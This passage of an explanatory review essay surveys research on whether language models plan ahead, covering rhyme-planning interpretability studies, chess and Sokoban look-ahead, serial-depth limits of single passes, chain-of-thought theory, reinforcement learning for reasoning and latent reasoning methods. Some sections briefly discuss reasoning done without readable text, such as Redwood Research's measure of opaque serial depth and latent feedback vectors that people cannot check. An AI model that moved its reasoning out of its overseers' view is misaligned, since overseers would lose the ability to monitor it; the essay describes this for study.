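This is strong evidence that a planned word can shape a line, but weaker evidence about how often Claude plans when researchers don't intervene. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so Claude may not always plan, or their tool may have missed some plans. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are the successes.

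The couplet comes closer to deliberation than a belief state does, because Claude had two candidate words available before it began the line. Suppressing "rabbit" led Claude to use "habit" instead, so "habit" was a real alternative. But the experiment doesn't show how Claude settled on "rabbit". Claude may have compared how well each word would complete the line, or "rabbit" may have had the stronger activation from the start, perhaps because of the carrot in the first line.

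### Planning in smaller models

Other researchers looked for the same mechanism in open models, whose activations anyone can inspect. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Google's small Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that pointed to a later word and, when suppressed, changed both that word and the words leading up to it. The features that favoured "habit" had an effect only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised the rhyme.

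The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it sorted a list of pairs by the second item in each, using an instruction that ended in the index "1". A feature for that "1" was active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests. The model switched between planning and improvising across similar tasks, and even from one token to the next.

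Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with model size, using five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task needs a plan of only two tokens. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an" rather than "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the others were in between.

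The models with 4 billion parameters or more had features for the planned word, such as "accountant", before they wrote the article. When the researchers deleted these features in cases where a model had succeeded, "an" became less likely. Multiplying the features by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, while boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Deleting or boosting the planned-word features had little effect on the cases that called for "a", which a model gets right by default.

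The effect of "accountant" features on the probability of "an" depends on intermediate features that favour "a" or "an", and not just on how often the two words appear together. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while freezing all the other features, most of the effect disappeared. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this explains their second task less well. In that task, a model has to write "there is 1" or "there are 2" after a small subtraction. Smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they weren't using the answer to choose the verb.

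Couplets require a longer plan, and the Qwen models planned much less when writing them. The researchers collected 985 first lines and had each model write a second line for each. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. Tracing how the models rhymed showed that they usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect line endings became active. These features directed attention back to the end of the first line, where the model got the sound it had to match.

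In a few cases, features for a specific word, such as "night", were active early enough to produce a whole phrase like "in the night". Adding these features to the opening of a children's story sometimes led a model to write such a phrase, and larger models did so more often. But the features occurred in only a small minority of couplets, and their effect depended on how strongly the researchers boosted them.

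Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training may do little to encourage planning. If a model in training wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on text that the model writes itself should encourage planning more. Two other results fit this idea, though neither tests it directly. Nainani and colleagues found that the version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction training also planned, but less successfully. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) compared more models and found that planning scores rose with both model size and instruction training.

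### Two tests of backward planning

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they wrote 105 first lines and averaged the activations at the end of those lines. They subtracted one sound's average from another's to get a direction, such as from "-ing" to "-ight". They then added this direction to the activations at a single token and let the model write the second line.

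In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did. The words leading up to it also changed. After a first line about freedom and a bird's wing, one Gemma model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote of soaring above "bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the earlier words led up to the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what remained, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". Nothing in this fragment shows that it comes from a poem, but if the model had built the line towards a rhyme with "brick", it should still write "trick" unusually often. All 23 models produced words with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at similar rates.

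The conclusion that even models with 1 billion parameters use backward planning seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found little of it in models with up to 14 billion. Both groups studied Qwen-3, so the choice of models can't fully explain the different results, and the main difference is in the tests they used.

Hanna and Ameisen also cut the last word from two versions of a second line, one written normally and one written while they steered the model towards a new rhyme. But they kept the first line in place and continued to steer while the model chose the missing word. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often after both versions, so they concluded that the steered line did not lead up to the rhyme any better than the normal one. However, the steering pushes the model towards the new rhyme, so the words of the line can have little effect. Maar and colleagues' test can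 detect a much weaker tendency for the line to lead up to the rhyme, because they removed both the first line and the steering so that only the words of the second line could affect the result.

The two groups also steered differently. Hanna and Ameisen selected rhyme features with a rule that they say misses many of them, and their steering produced the new rhyme only about 40% of the time in the larger models. The other group averaged over dozens of lines, which probably captures more of what distinguishes one rhyme from another. Steering that only partly changes the plan will understate the plan's effect on the line.

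The deletion test also has a weakness. A first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about the moon, and such a line often ends in "light" whether or not the model planned it. The steering results reduce this worry, because averaging over lines on many subjects should remove most of the subject matter and leave the sound. On balance, the two sets of results are compatible. The words of the second line do lean towards the coming rhyme, but only slightly in most of these models, which produce the rhyme mainly by looking back at the first line.

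### A plan or a memory of the rhyme word?

Changing the activations at the end of the first line can change the rhyme without changing a plan. If the altered token is the rhyme word, the intervention resembles editing the prompt. A model given "fear" instead of "fright" will produce a different rhyme, even if it chooses that rhyme only when it reaches the end of the next line.

Ma and Rui tried to separate plans from memories by comparing the rhyme word with the line break after it. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and this signal grew stronger with model size in all three families. To test whether the models used this signal, the researchers ran a model on a line ending in "fear", copied its activations at one token into a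 run on the same line ending in "fright", and checked which rhyme the model wrote.

Copying the activations at the rhyme word across all layers switched the rhyme in 75 to 85% of completions in the largest model of each family. In one example, a line that should have rhymed with "fright" became "and hoped that someone would appear". Copying the activations at the line break switched the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but only 1% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 2% in Llama-3.1-70B. The rate was no higher than 7% in any other model.

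In most of these models, the information at the line break was easy to decode but had almost no effect on the rhyme. These models used the earlier rhyme word each time they produced a rhyme. This confirms the objection that decoding alone doesn't establish a plan.

In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Copying a single layer there switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time, with a plausible range of 48 to 78% because there were only five pairs of prompts. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of this effect. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma-2-9B, but not in most other models. It isn't clear why Gemma models differ, but size can't be the only reason, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

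Even in Gemma, the state at the line break may encode only the required sound, not a specific word. Ma and Rui copied that entire state, so their experiment doesn't show which it encodes. Claude 3.5 Haiku is still the clearest case of a model choosing specific words before it begins a line.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the position test from the Claude study on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, adding a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from about 0.000005% to 46%, but only at the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. Jacopin first presented this as a replication of Anthropic's planning site, but reported in a July 2026 correction that the same intervention had no effect at the line break in either model. Adding a feature just before a word can change the prediction of that word without any plan, so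 these results provide no evidence that either model plans across a line.

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Several kinds of planning increased with model size, so these results are probably not an upper limit on how much the strongest current models plan.

### How far ahead, and how many options?

Good causal evidence exists only for short plans, which cover an article and its noun, a phrase, a few tokens of code, or a line of verse. Dong and colleagues predicted traits of whole responses, but their evidence is only correlational.

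How far ahead a model plans may depend mostly on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. In one, the models learned an invented grammar in which most rules concern nearby tokens. In the other, they received a list of connections between numbered points and had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal.

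The researchers compressed the activations for the prompt into a small set of codes and did the same for the activations behind each later token. They then measured how much information the codes shared:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if the two codes are independent, and it grows as one becomes more informative about the other.

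In the grammar task, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens, but it stayed high in the path task. For short paths, which have two points between the start and the goal, the prompt activations carried more information about the second point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the models worked backwards from the goal, as a person might.

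The path task also tested whether a model's activations reflected an alternative solution when it solved a problem. Each problem had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no points with either. On short paths, the activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths, which the standard model solved only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45.

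The activations thus distinguish a valid alternative from an invalid one, although both appear in the prompt. But the model may not have compared the two valid paths. A network could find one route by marking every point that lies on any route from start to goal, which would also leave a trace of the second path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they can't tell whether the unused path influenced the choice. They also don't treat shared information as a direct measure of planning.

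The best causal evidence that a model represents alternative plans is the "rabbit" and "habit" example, and the best statistical evidence comes from small models trained to find paths. None of these studies shows a language model rejecting one plan because another scored better.

### Do plans firm up as a model writes?

Blondel and colleagues' theorem implies that an ideal next-token model takes every possible ending into account, yet the plans that researchers find are mostly short. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer an explanation for the gap. In a simplified form of their account, the probability of a planned response s, given a prompt I, is

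P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

Prompts written by people differ slightly from the text a model produces. Yan and colleagues argue that such a prompt leaves many responses plausible, so the model's general expectations, P(s), have a large influence at first. As the model writes, its own text makes up more of the context, and it interprets that text with less uncertainty. The first factor then narrows, and the plan shifts before it settles.

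The researchers tested this by asking two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to guess the heights of randomly chosen British adults. Each model produced 69 lists of 60 numbers, each list starting with a different number. The researchers used the model's activations at each comma to predict the third number after it. The predictions were weak early in the lists, but the R² later rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen, which they interpret as stronger planning.

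Repetition could produce the same result. The researchers used greedy decoding, which often makes small models repeat themselves. If a list has settled into repeating 172, 165, 180, the current number determines the third one after it, so, as with counting, activations that merely encode the current number will predict it perfectly. The instructions also asked for random people, so a model that followed them well would write numbers that are hard to predict. An R² near 1 means the lists had become almost completely regular.

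Yan and colleagues don't report a check for repetition. They chose the task partly because it asks for independent guesses, but the guesses may not have been independent. A better test would predict each number from the preceding numbers alone, then measure whether adding the activations improves the prediction. Until someone runs it, the rising R² is weak evidence that plans become more definite.

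Their second experiment asked the models to continue a list of 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve. The models' first numbers were often too low. The researchers then started a new list from the models' own numbers, expecting a smaller bias. Llama's first number moved significantly closer to the true average in three of the seven conditions, but significantly further away in two. For example, it moved from −1.9 to 9.4 when the average was 10, but from 29.4 to 33.7 when the average was 30. For Qwen, none of the differences was significant. These results only partly support the theory, and they concern bias in the output more than planning.

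Dong and colleagues found a different pattern in stories and exam questions. Their probes predicted the outcome well at the start of a response, less well in the middle and well again near the end. The late rise could reflect a firmer plan or just the clues accumulated in the text.

### Look-ahead in game-playing networks

Game-playing networks show more clearly that training can produce look-ahead without written steps. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero without the engine's search. The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board much as a language model treats a token.

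In positions with a single best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. When the researchers altered the activations on individual squares, changes to the squares involved in that later move had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its current move. The network's representation of the later move therefore influenced its current choice, much as a planned rhyme influences the words before it.

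Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can ruin a level by pushing a box into a corner. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in search. It solved more levels when they gave it extra computation before its first move, and in hard positions it sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute. Probes could predict its future moves from its activations, and changing the activations along the directions the probes used changed those moves.

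In later work, the researchers found that the network builds its plans by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, the network weakens the last few steps so another path can replace them. This is much closer to deliberation than anything yet found in a language model's forward pass, because the network replaces one candidate path with another and acts on the result.

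As Jacopin points out, training had rewarded the Sokoban network for solving a planning problem. Its architecture also differs from a language model's because it runs its layers repeatedly and can revise a plan each time. A language model would have to look ahead within a single pass, as Leela's network does.

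## What can a chain of thought do that a single pass cannot?

Like the Sokoban network, a language model runs its layers repeatedly when it writes more than one token, and it can use the extra runs by writing down intermediate results. Researchers call the text it writes before the answer a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought.

### Why the number of layers matters

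Ten people can count ballots faster than one because they count separate batches at the same time, but they can't speed up a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. A calculation's serial depth is the length of its longest sequence of steps that must be done in order.

A forward pass does a lot of arithmetic but has little serial depth, because each layer handles all the tokens at once. A longer prompt gives each layer more vectors to work on without adding layers. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, no calculation can go through more than 34 layers before the model produces the next token.

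The cache of earlier activations doesn't remove this limit. When the model computes token 400, its tenth layer can use the ninth layer's output at token 50, but not the top layer's. Only the chosen token passes from the top layer back to the bottom. Each written token therefore allows another 34 layers of work that build on the last result, and a chain of 1,000 tokens allows about 34,000 layers in sequence.

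Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* estimates how much reasoning a system could do without putting it into words. Its measure is the length of the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read, such as a written token.

### Five objects and a long list of swaps

Suppose five objects stand in the order A B C D E. Swapping the first and second gives B A C D E, swapping the second and fifth then gives B E C D A, and swapping the first and third gives C E B D A. A person, or a model with a chain of thought, can follow a list of swaps of any length by writing down the new order after each one, since each new order depends only on the previous order and the current swap.

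A model that has to answer at once must work out the final order from the whole list of swaps in a fixed number of layers. Some questions about the list are easy to answer this way, such as whether the number of swaps is odd, because counting can be done in parallel. Mathematicians also know how to find the final order of four or fewer objects in a fixed number of parallel steps. Nobody has found a way to do this for five objects, and probably none exists.

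The reason for thinking so comes from the theory of circuits, which are networks of gates that compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY (whether more than half of the inputs are 1). In a class of circuits called TC⁰, the number of gates can grow with the length of the input, for example as its square, but the number of layers stays fixed. Earlier work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems that TC⁰ circuits can solve, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

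Another class, NC¹, lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input's length. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the five-object problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve it in one pass at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most experts believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it, so the impossibility result depends on that conjecture.

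In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) also studied transformers that round every number to a fixed number of bits after each addition, as real hardware does. These transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, which has no MAJORITY gates. Mathematicians have proved that the five-object problem is outside AC⁰, so we know without relying on a conjecture that these transformers cannot solve it.

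Both groups also worked out what a chain of thought adds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that the answer depends on how the chain's length grows with the length of the input, n:

| Length of the chain | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n tokens | At most what a computer with about log n bits of memory can |
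| About n tokens | At least everything a finite-state machine can, including the five-object problem |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

The results in the last two rows rely on the extra assumptions that attention spreads evenly over the tokens it selects and excludes the current token, and that the network's normalisation step is slightly more flexible than the standard one.

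In their main proof, Li and colleagues start with any circuit of T gates and build a transformer that writes T tokens, each giving the output of one gate. To write the next token, the transformer looks up the two earlier outputs that the next gate needs and combines them. Li and colleagues also explain that a chain of about log n tokens adds almost nothing, because there are so few possible chains of that length that a shallow circuit could check all of them at once.

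These theorems describe what some setting of the weights could compute, but training may not find that setting. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on the five-object problem. The models solved it well with a chain, even when they had few layers, but without one they mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions.

The impossibility result also concerns inputs of unlimited length. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, doubling the number of swaps it covers with each round. If each round took one layer, 34 layers could cover about 17 billion swaps, so the theorem doesn't explain why a large model fails on a list of a dozen.

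### How the limit looks in practice

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how many items small transformers can track, using a variant of the five-object problem with 60 possible answers. Without a chain, two-layer models could track about 8 items, four-layer models about 30 and eight-layer models about 110. Models trained with a chain solved every length up to the longest tested, 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

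He and colleagues also prove a general version of this result. If you replace a chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, the model can do no better than the best shallow circuit, however you trained it. The proof is short, because writing the replacement and then answering takes a fixed number of passes, and a fixed number of shallow steps is still shallow. The claim that the best shallow circuit can only guess on the five-object problem depends on the same unproved conjecture as before.

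He and colleagues then gave Qwen3 models the problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B named the right final position 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without a chain, no model scored above 3% at any length. They present this as the predicted drop, but four rotations need very little serial depth, and the models did just as badly on two related problems that a single pass can solve in theory. A likelier explanation is that the models never learned to do this kind of task without writing out the steps.

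Four open reasoning models also depended heavily on their chains of thought in ordinary mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing the chain with filler cut accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved 13 to 33% of the problems, and the largest did best. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder American school competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 percentage points to zero.

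### What models can do without writing

Researchers often test reasoning in a single pass with questions that require combining facts. To answer "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?", a model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts so that they couldn't have memorised the combined answer. In a single pass, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned from ordinary text.

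Newer models do much better with natural facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, tested models on questions designed to make guessing and memorisation difficult. GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% and 34%. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. Greenblatt had to use a workaround to stop Gemini from reasoning in text, and says there is a small chance that it sometimes still did so out of view, which would make its scores too high.

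Scale seems to matter a lot. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. The models gave people's birth years almost perfectly when asked directly. When they first had to identify an intermediate person, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and most of the others scored close to chance. Most of the advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came first. The paper also points out that latent and written steps can multiply, so a model that takes two steps per written line could reason twice as deep in the same number of lines.

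Gemini got its best scores in Greenblatt's test when filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, separated the question from the answer. Without filler, it answered 46% of two-step questions and 18% of three-step ones. Filler contains no information about the problem, but in Greenblatt's related experiments on competition mathematics it raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Describing the filler as a distraction made almost no difference, which suggests that filler doesn't help just by prompting the model to try harder.

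One task in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) was to solve a short system of equations, such as finding 3y − 79 when x = 51 and y = 2x − 21. Here y is 81, so the answer is 164. Adding dots before the answer raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, from 31% to 61%. The researchers could read intermediate values, such as the 81, from the network's activations at the dots.

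They also took the cached activations at the dots from one problem and put them into another with a different value of y. The answer matching the transplanted value rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 6% of cases. The model was therefore using what it had computed at the dots.

Filler tokens such as dots still don't give a model more serial depth. Their content is fixed in advance, so they can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. They do give the model more positions where it can compute in parallel. Brauer and colleagues' readouts fit this account. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With dots, they appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out a derivation, each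 value appeared just before the model wrote it.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, from December 2025, Greenblatt also estimates how long a mathematics problem can be for a model to solve it half the time without a chain of thought. Length is the time a good competitor in school mathematics contests would need. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3.5 minutes, and it had been doubling about every nine months. If the trend has continued, the best models of late 2026 are at about nine minutes. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, so the growth rate is probably more reliable than the number of minutes.

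### How models learn to reason at length

Early on, models produced chains of thought by imitating worked examples or following an instruction to go step by step. Reasoning models get most of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the answers and training makes successful responses more likely. DeepSeek described the method in detail in its January 2025 report, *DeepSeek-R1*.

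For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts. A correct answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt according to how the attempt compares with the rest of its group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because every attempt gets the same reward.

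A model can learn to check its work without being shown how. Some early attempts include a check or a change of approach, and these end in correct answers more often. Training rewards correct answers, so it makes checks and changes of approach more common. DeepSeek trained a model this way that had seen no worked examples of long reasoning, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to re-examine steps and start over.

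A chain like this appears to meet the definition of deliberation, which was hard to demonstrate in experiments on single passes. The candidates are whole approaches to a problem, and the model compares them in the text and rejects some. This doesn't establish that the written comparison determines the answer.

Reinforcement learning doesn't move the serial computation from the chain of thought into the forward pass. He et al. used reinforcement learning to train small models on their problem with 60 possible answers. The models reached 71 to 80% accuracy with a chain of thought and fell to chance when the researchers erased it.

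A reasoning model can also spend more computation on the same question by writing more, which researchers call test-time computation. He et al. cut off Qwen3-32B's chains of thought on the 2024 AIME and made the model answer immediately. It solved 13% of the problems with the first quarter of its chain, 33% with half, 60% with three quarters and 82% with all of it. These figures closely follow how often the kept part already contained the right answer, so the model was still finding answers late in the chain.

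*Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared nine models on mathematics, calendar planning, navigation and some problems that are very hard for any known algorithm. It found that the benefits of writing more varied by task and shrank as problems became more complex. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that on some problems, such as finding out whether two points in a network are connected, one long chain can achieve as much as exponentially many short ones. Separate short attempts can't build on one another's results. Some newer tests are designed to require long chains. *LongCoT* (2026), for example, contains 2,500 problems whose steps are individually manageable but take tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens in total.

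### Does the training create new ability?

Reinforcement learning can only reward attempts that the model already makes. In 2025 Yue and colleagues argued, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, that the training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. They compared trained models with the base models they came from, using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

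pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had many attempts, often hundreds.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0%. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average success rate is 45% and the base model's is 5.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the chance of at least one success averages 50% for the trained model and 96% for the base model, because the trained model never solves the second problem.

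Another 2025 result suggests that some training mainly brings out existing habits. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, which can't teach it mathematics, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. But the effect mostly didn't appear in other model families, so it may reflect Qwen's earlier training more than reinforcement learning in general.

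Critics replied that pass@k overstates the base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts can get some right through faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and another model judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME at every number of attempts. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt.

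The replies make it hard to maintain that reinforcement learning never adds ability, though Yue and colleagues' finding probably holds for many short training runs. The dispute also matters less for deliberation than it seems to. If a base model solves a problem only once in 256 attempts, someone else has to pick out the correct attempt. A trained model that drops wrong approaches as it writes does some of that selection itself, even if it could occasionally have written the same solution before training.

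### The case that language models cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has made the best-known case that language models can't plan. In the 2024 position paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, he and his colleagues argue that a model uses the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the problem, while planning requires search that grows with the problem. They conclude that a language model retrieves something similar to plans in its training data and can't work out new ones.

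Their main evidence comes from PlanBench, a set of planning tests. In one, Blocksworld, the model has to list moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. GPT-4 solved about a third of these problems. "Mystery" Blocksworld is logically the same but uses unrelated words, such as "attack" and "feast" for moves. The change of words makes no difference to a planning program, but language models of the time solved up to 63% of the ordinary problems and no more than about 5% of the disguised ones.

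Reasoning models did much better within months. Kambhampati's group reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. But it solved only 24% of problems needing at least 20 moves, and it often invented plans for problems with no solution. A year later, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested newer models on tasks based on an international planning competition. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the words still lowered the models' scores, but less than in earlier studies.

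The argument from constant computation is sound for a single token, and the theorems on serial depth support it. It doesn't extend to a whole response, because a reasoning model can write more tokens for harder problems. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that, with a long enough chain, a transformer can in principle simulate any computer program, including a planner. Models still do worse on disguised problems, which suggests that they rely partly on familiar wording, unlike a pure search procedure.

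Research mathematics in 2026 provides a much harder test. Experts had failed for years to settle the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who posed the conjecture, reported that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have understood it.

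Nobody had proved this conjecture, so there was no proof for a model to retrieve. A system built on a language model must have produced a long argument whose early steps serve later ones, and "approximate retrieval" therefore no longer adequately describes what such systems do. But Kambhampati's group never denied that language models could be useful inside a larger system. They recommended that models propose plans and separate, reliable programs check them. A multi-day run by a research system may succeed partly because of a similar arrangement.

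### The model and the search around it

A program around a model can do planning that is easily mistaken for the model's own. *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program. Before each step, it has the model write several possible continuations a few steps ahead. It picks one at random, weighted by the probability the model gives each, then keeps only the first step and starts again. On simulated household tasks, the program raised success by 25.3% over a standard method without changing the model's weights.

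The same model produces both the suggestions and the scores, but the program makes it generate alternatives and chooses among them. This works because models recognise mistakes better in hindsight. When Llama 3 8B scored solutions to school mathematics problems, it usually rated the first wrong step as highly as a correct one, but the error was easy to spot a few steps later.

Ma and colleagues also conclude that the model itself is short-sighted in about 60% of its solutions. The model writes each response by choosing the most likely word at every step. They count a solution as myopic if they can find a response whose probability is more than 0.01 higher. However, a perfect predictor can fail this test. Suppose "no, never" has a probability of 40%, and five responses that begin with "yes" have 12% each. "Yes" is the more likely first word, at 60%, but every response that begins with it is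 less likely than "no, never". The shortfall comes from choosing the most likely word each time, so it doesn't show that the model ignored what comes next.

Researchers could test research systems the way Leela was tested, by separating the model from the search around it. They could run the same model alone, with one long chain and the same total number of tokens, and see how much it still solves. Models already do well on PlanBench and AIME with a single chain, so they do some of the search themselves. For the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, the public result shows what the combined system can do, but not how the work was divided between the model and the system around it.

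### Moving the extra steps into activations

Since only the chosen word reaches the next pass, several groups have tried to give models extra serial steps without words. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two such designs, COCONUT and CODI. Both feed the network's final vector back in as input, as if it were a token, a set number of times before the model starts its answer. COCONUT's training replaces parts of a written chain of thought with these vectors in stages. CODI's training teaches the model to compress the written reasoning into them.

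Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, use the same kind of feedback to make a model look ahead. Their example is a small Sudoku in which the first empty cell could hold a 1 or a 3. A later cell can hold only a 3, which rules out a 3 in the first. A model that has to fill in the first cell immediately may get it wrong, but it avoids the mistake if it works out the later cell first.

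Latent lookahead pauses at selected tokens and feeds the model's top-layer vector back in several times. Training pushes the first of these vectors to predict the next token, the second to predict the one after it, and so on. The vectors can all exchange information through attention, so a conclusion about a later token can change the prediction for an earlier one. The model then writes only the next token.

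Noci and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with a version that added the same number of blank "pause" tokens:

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (logic questions) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Pause tokens add computation but no serial depth, so the difference between the last two columns suggests how much serial depth helps. The difference is large for the full Sudoku and small for mazes. Noci and colleagues also report that the vectors can represent several possible states at once, which would let a model keep alternatives open where a written chain has to choose one. However, these are small models trained for one puzzle at a time.

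Ordinary models have to write text to do more sequential steps of computation than their layers allow. Feeding vectors back into the model removes that need, but people can't check reasoning steps they can't read. *StepJEPA* (2026) addresses this by making each fed-back vector stand for a whole step of reasoning, such as one line of arithmetic, and it can translate the vectors back into readable steps.

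Latent steps can replace a chain of thought only if their number grows with the size of the problem. He and colleagues point out that a fixed number of latent steps, like a fixed number of layers, is still a shallow computation. On the five-object problem, a model with ten latent steps would track a longer list of swaps than a model with none, but it would fail in the same way once the list was long enough.

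## Does the written reasoning decide the answer?

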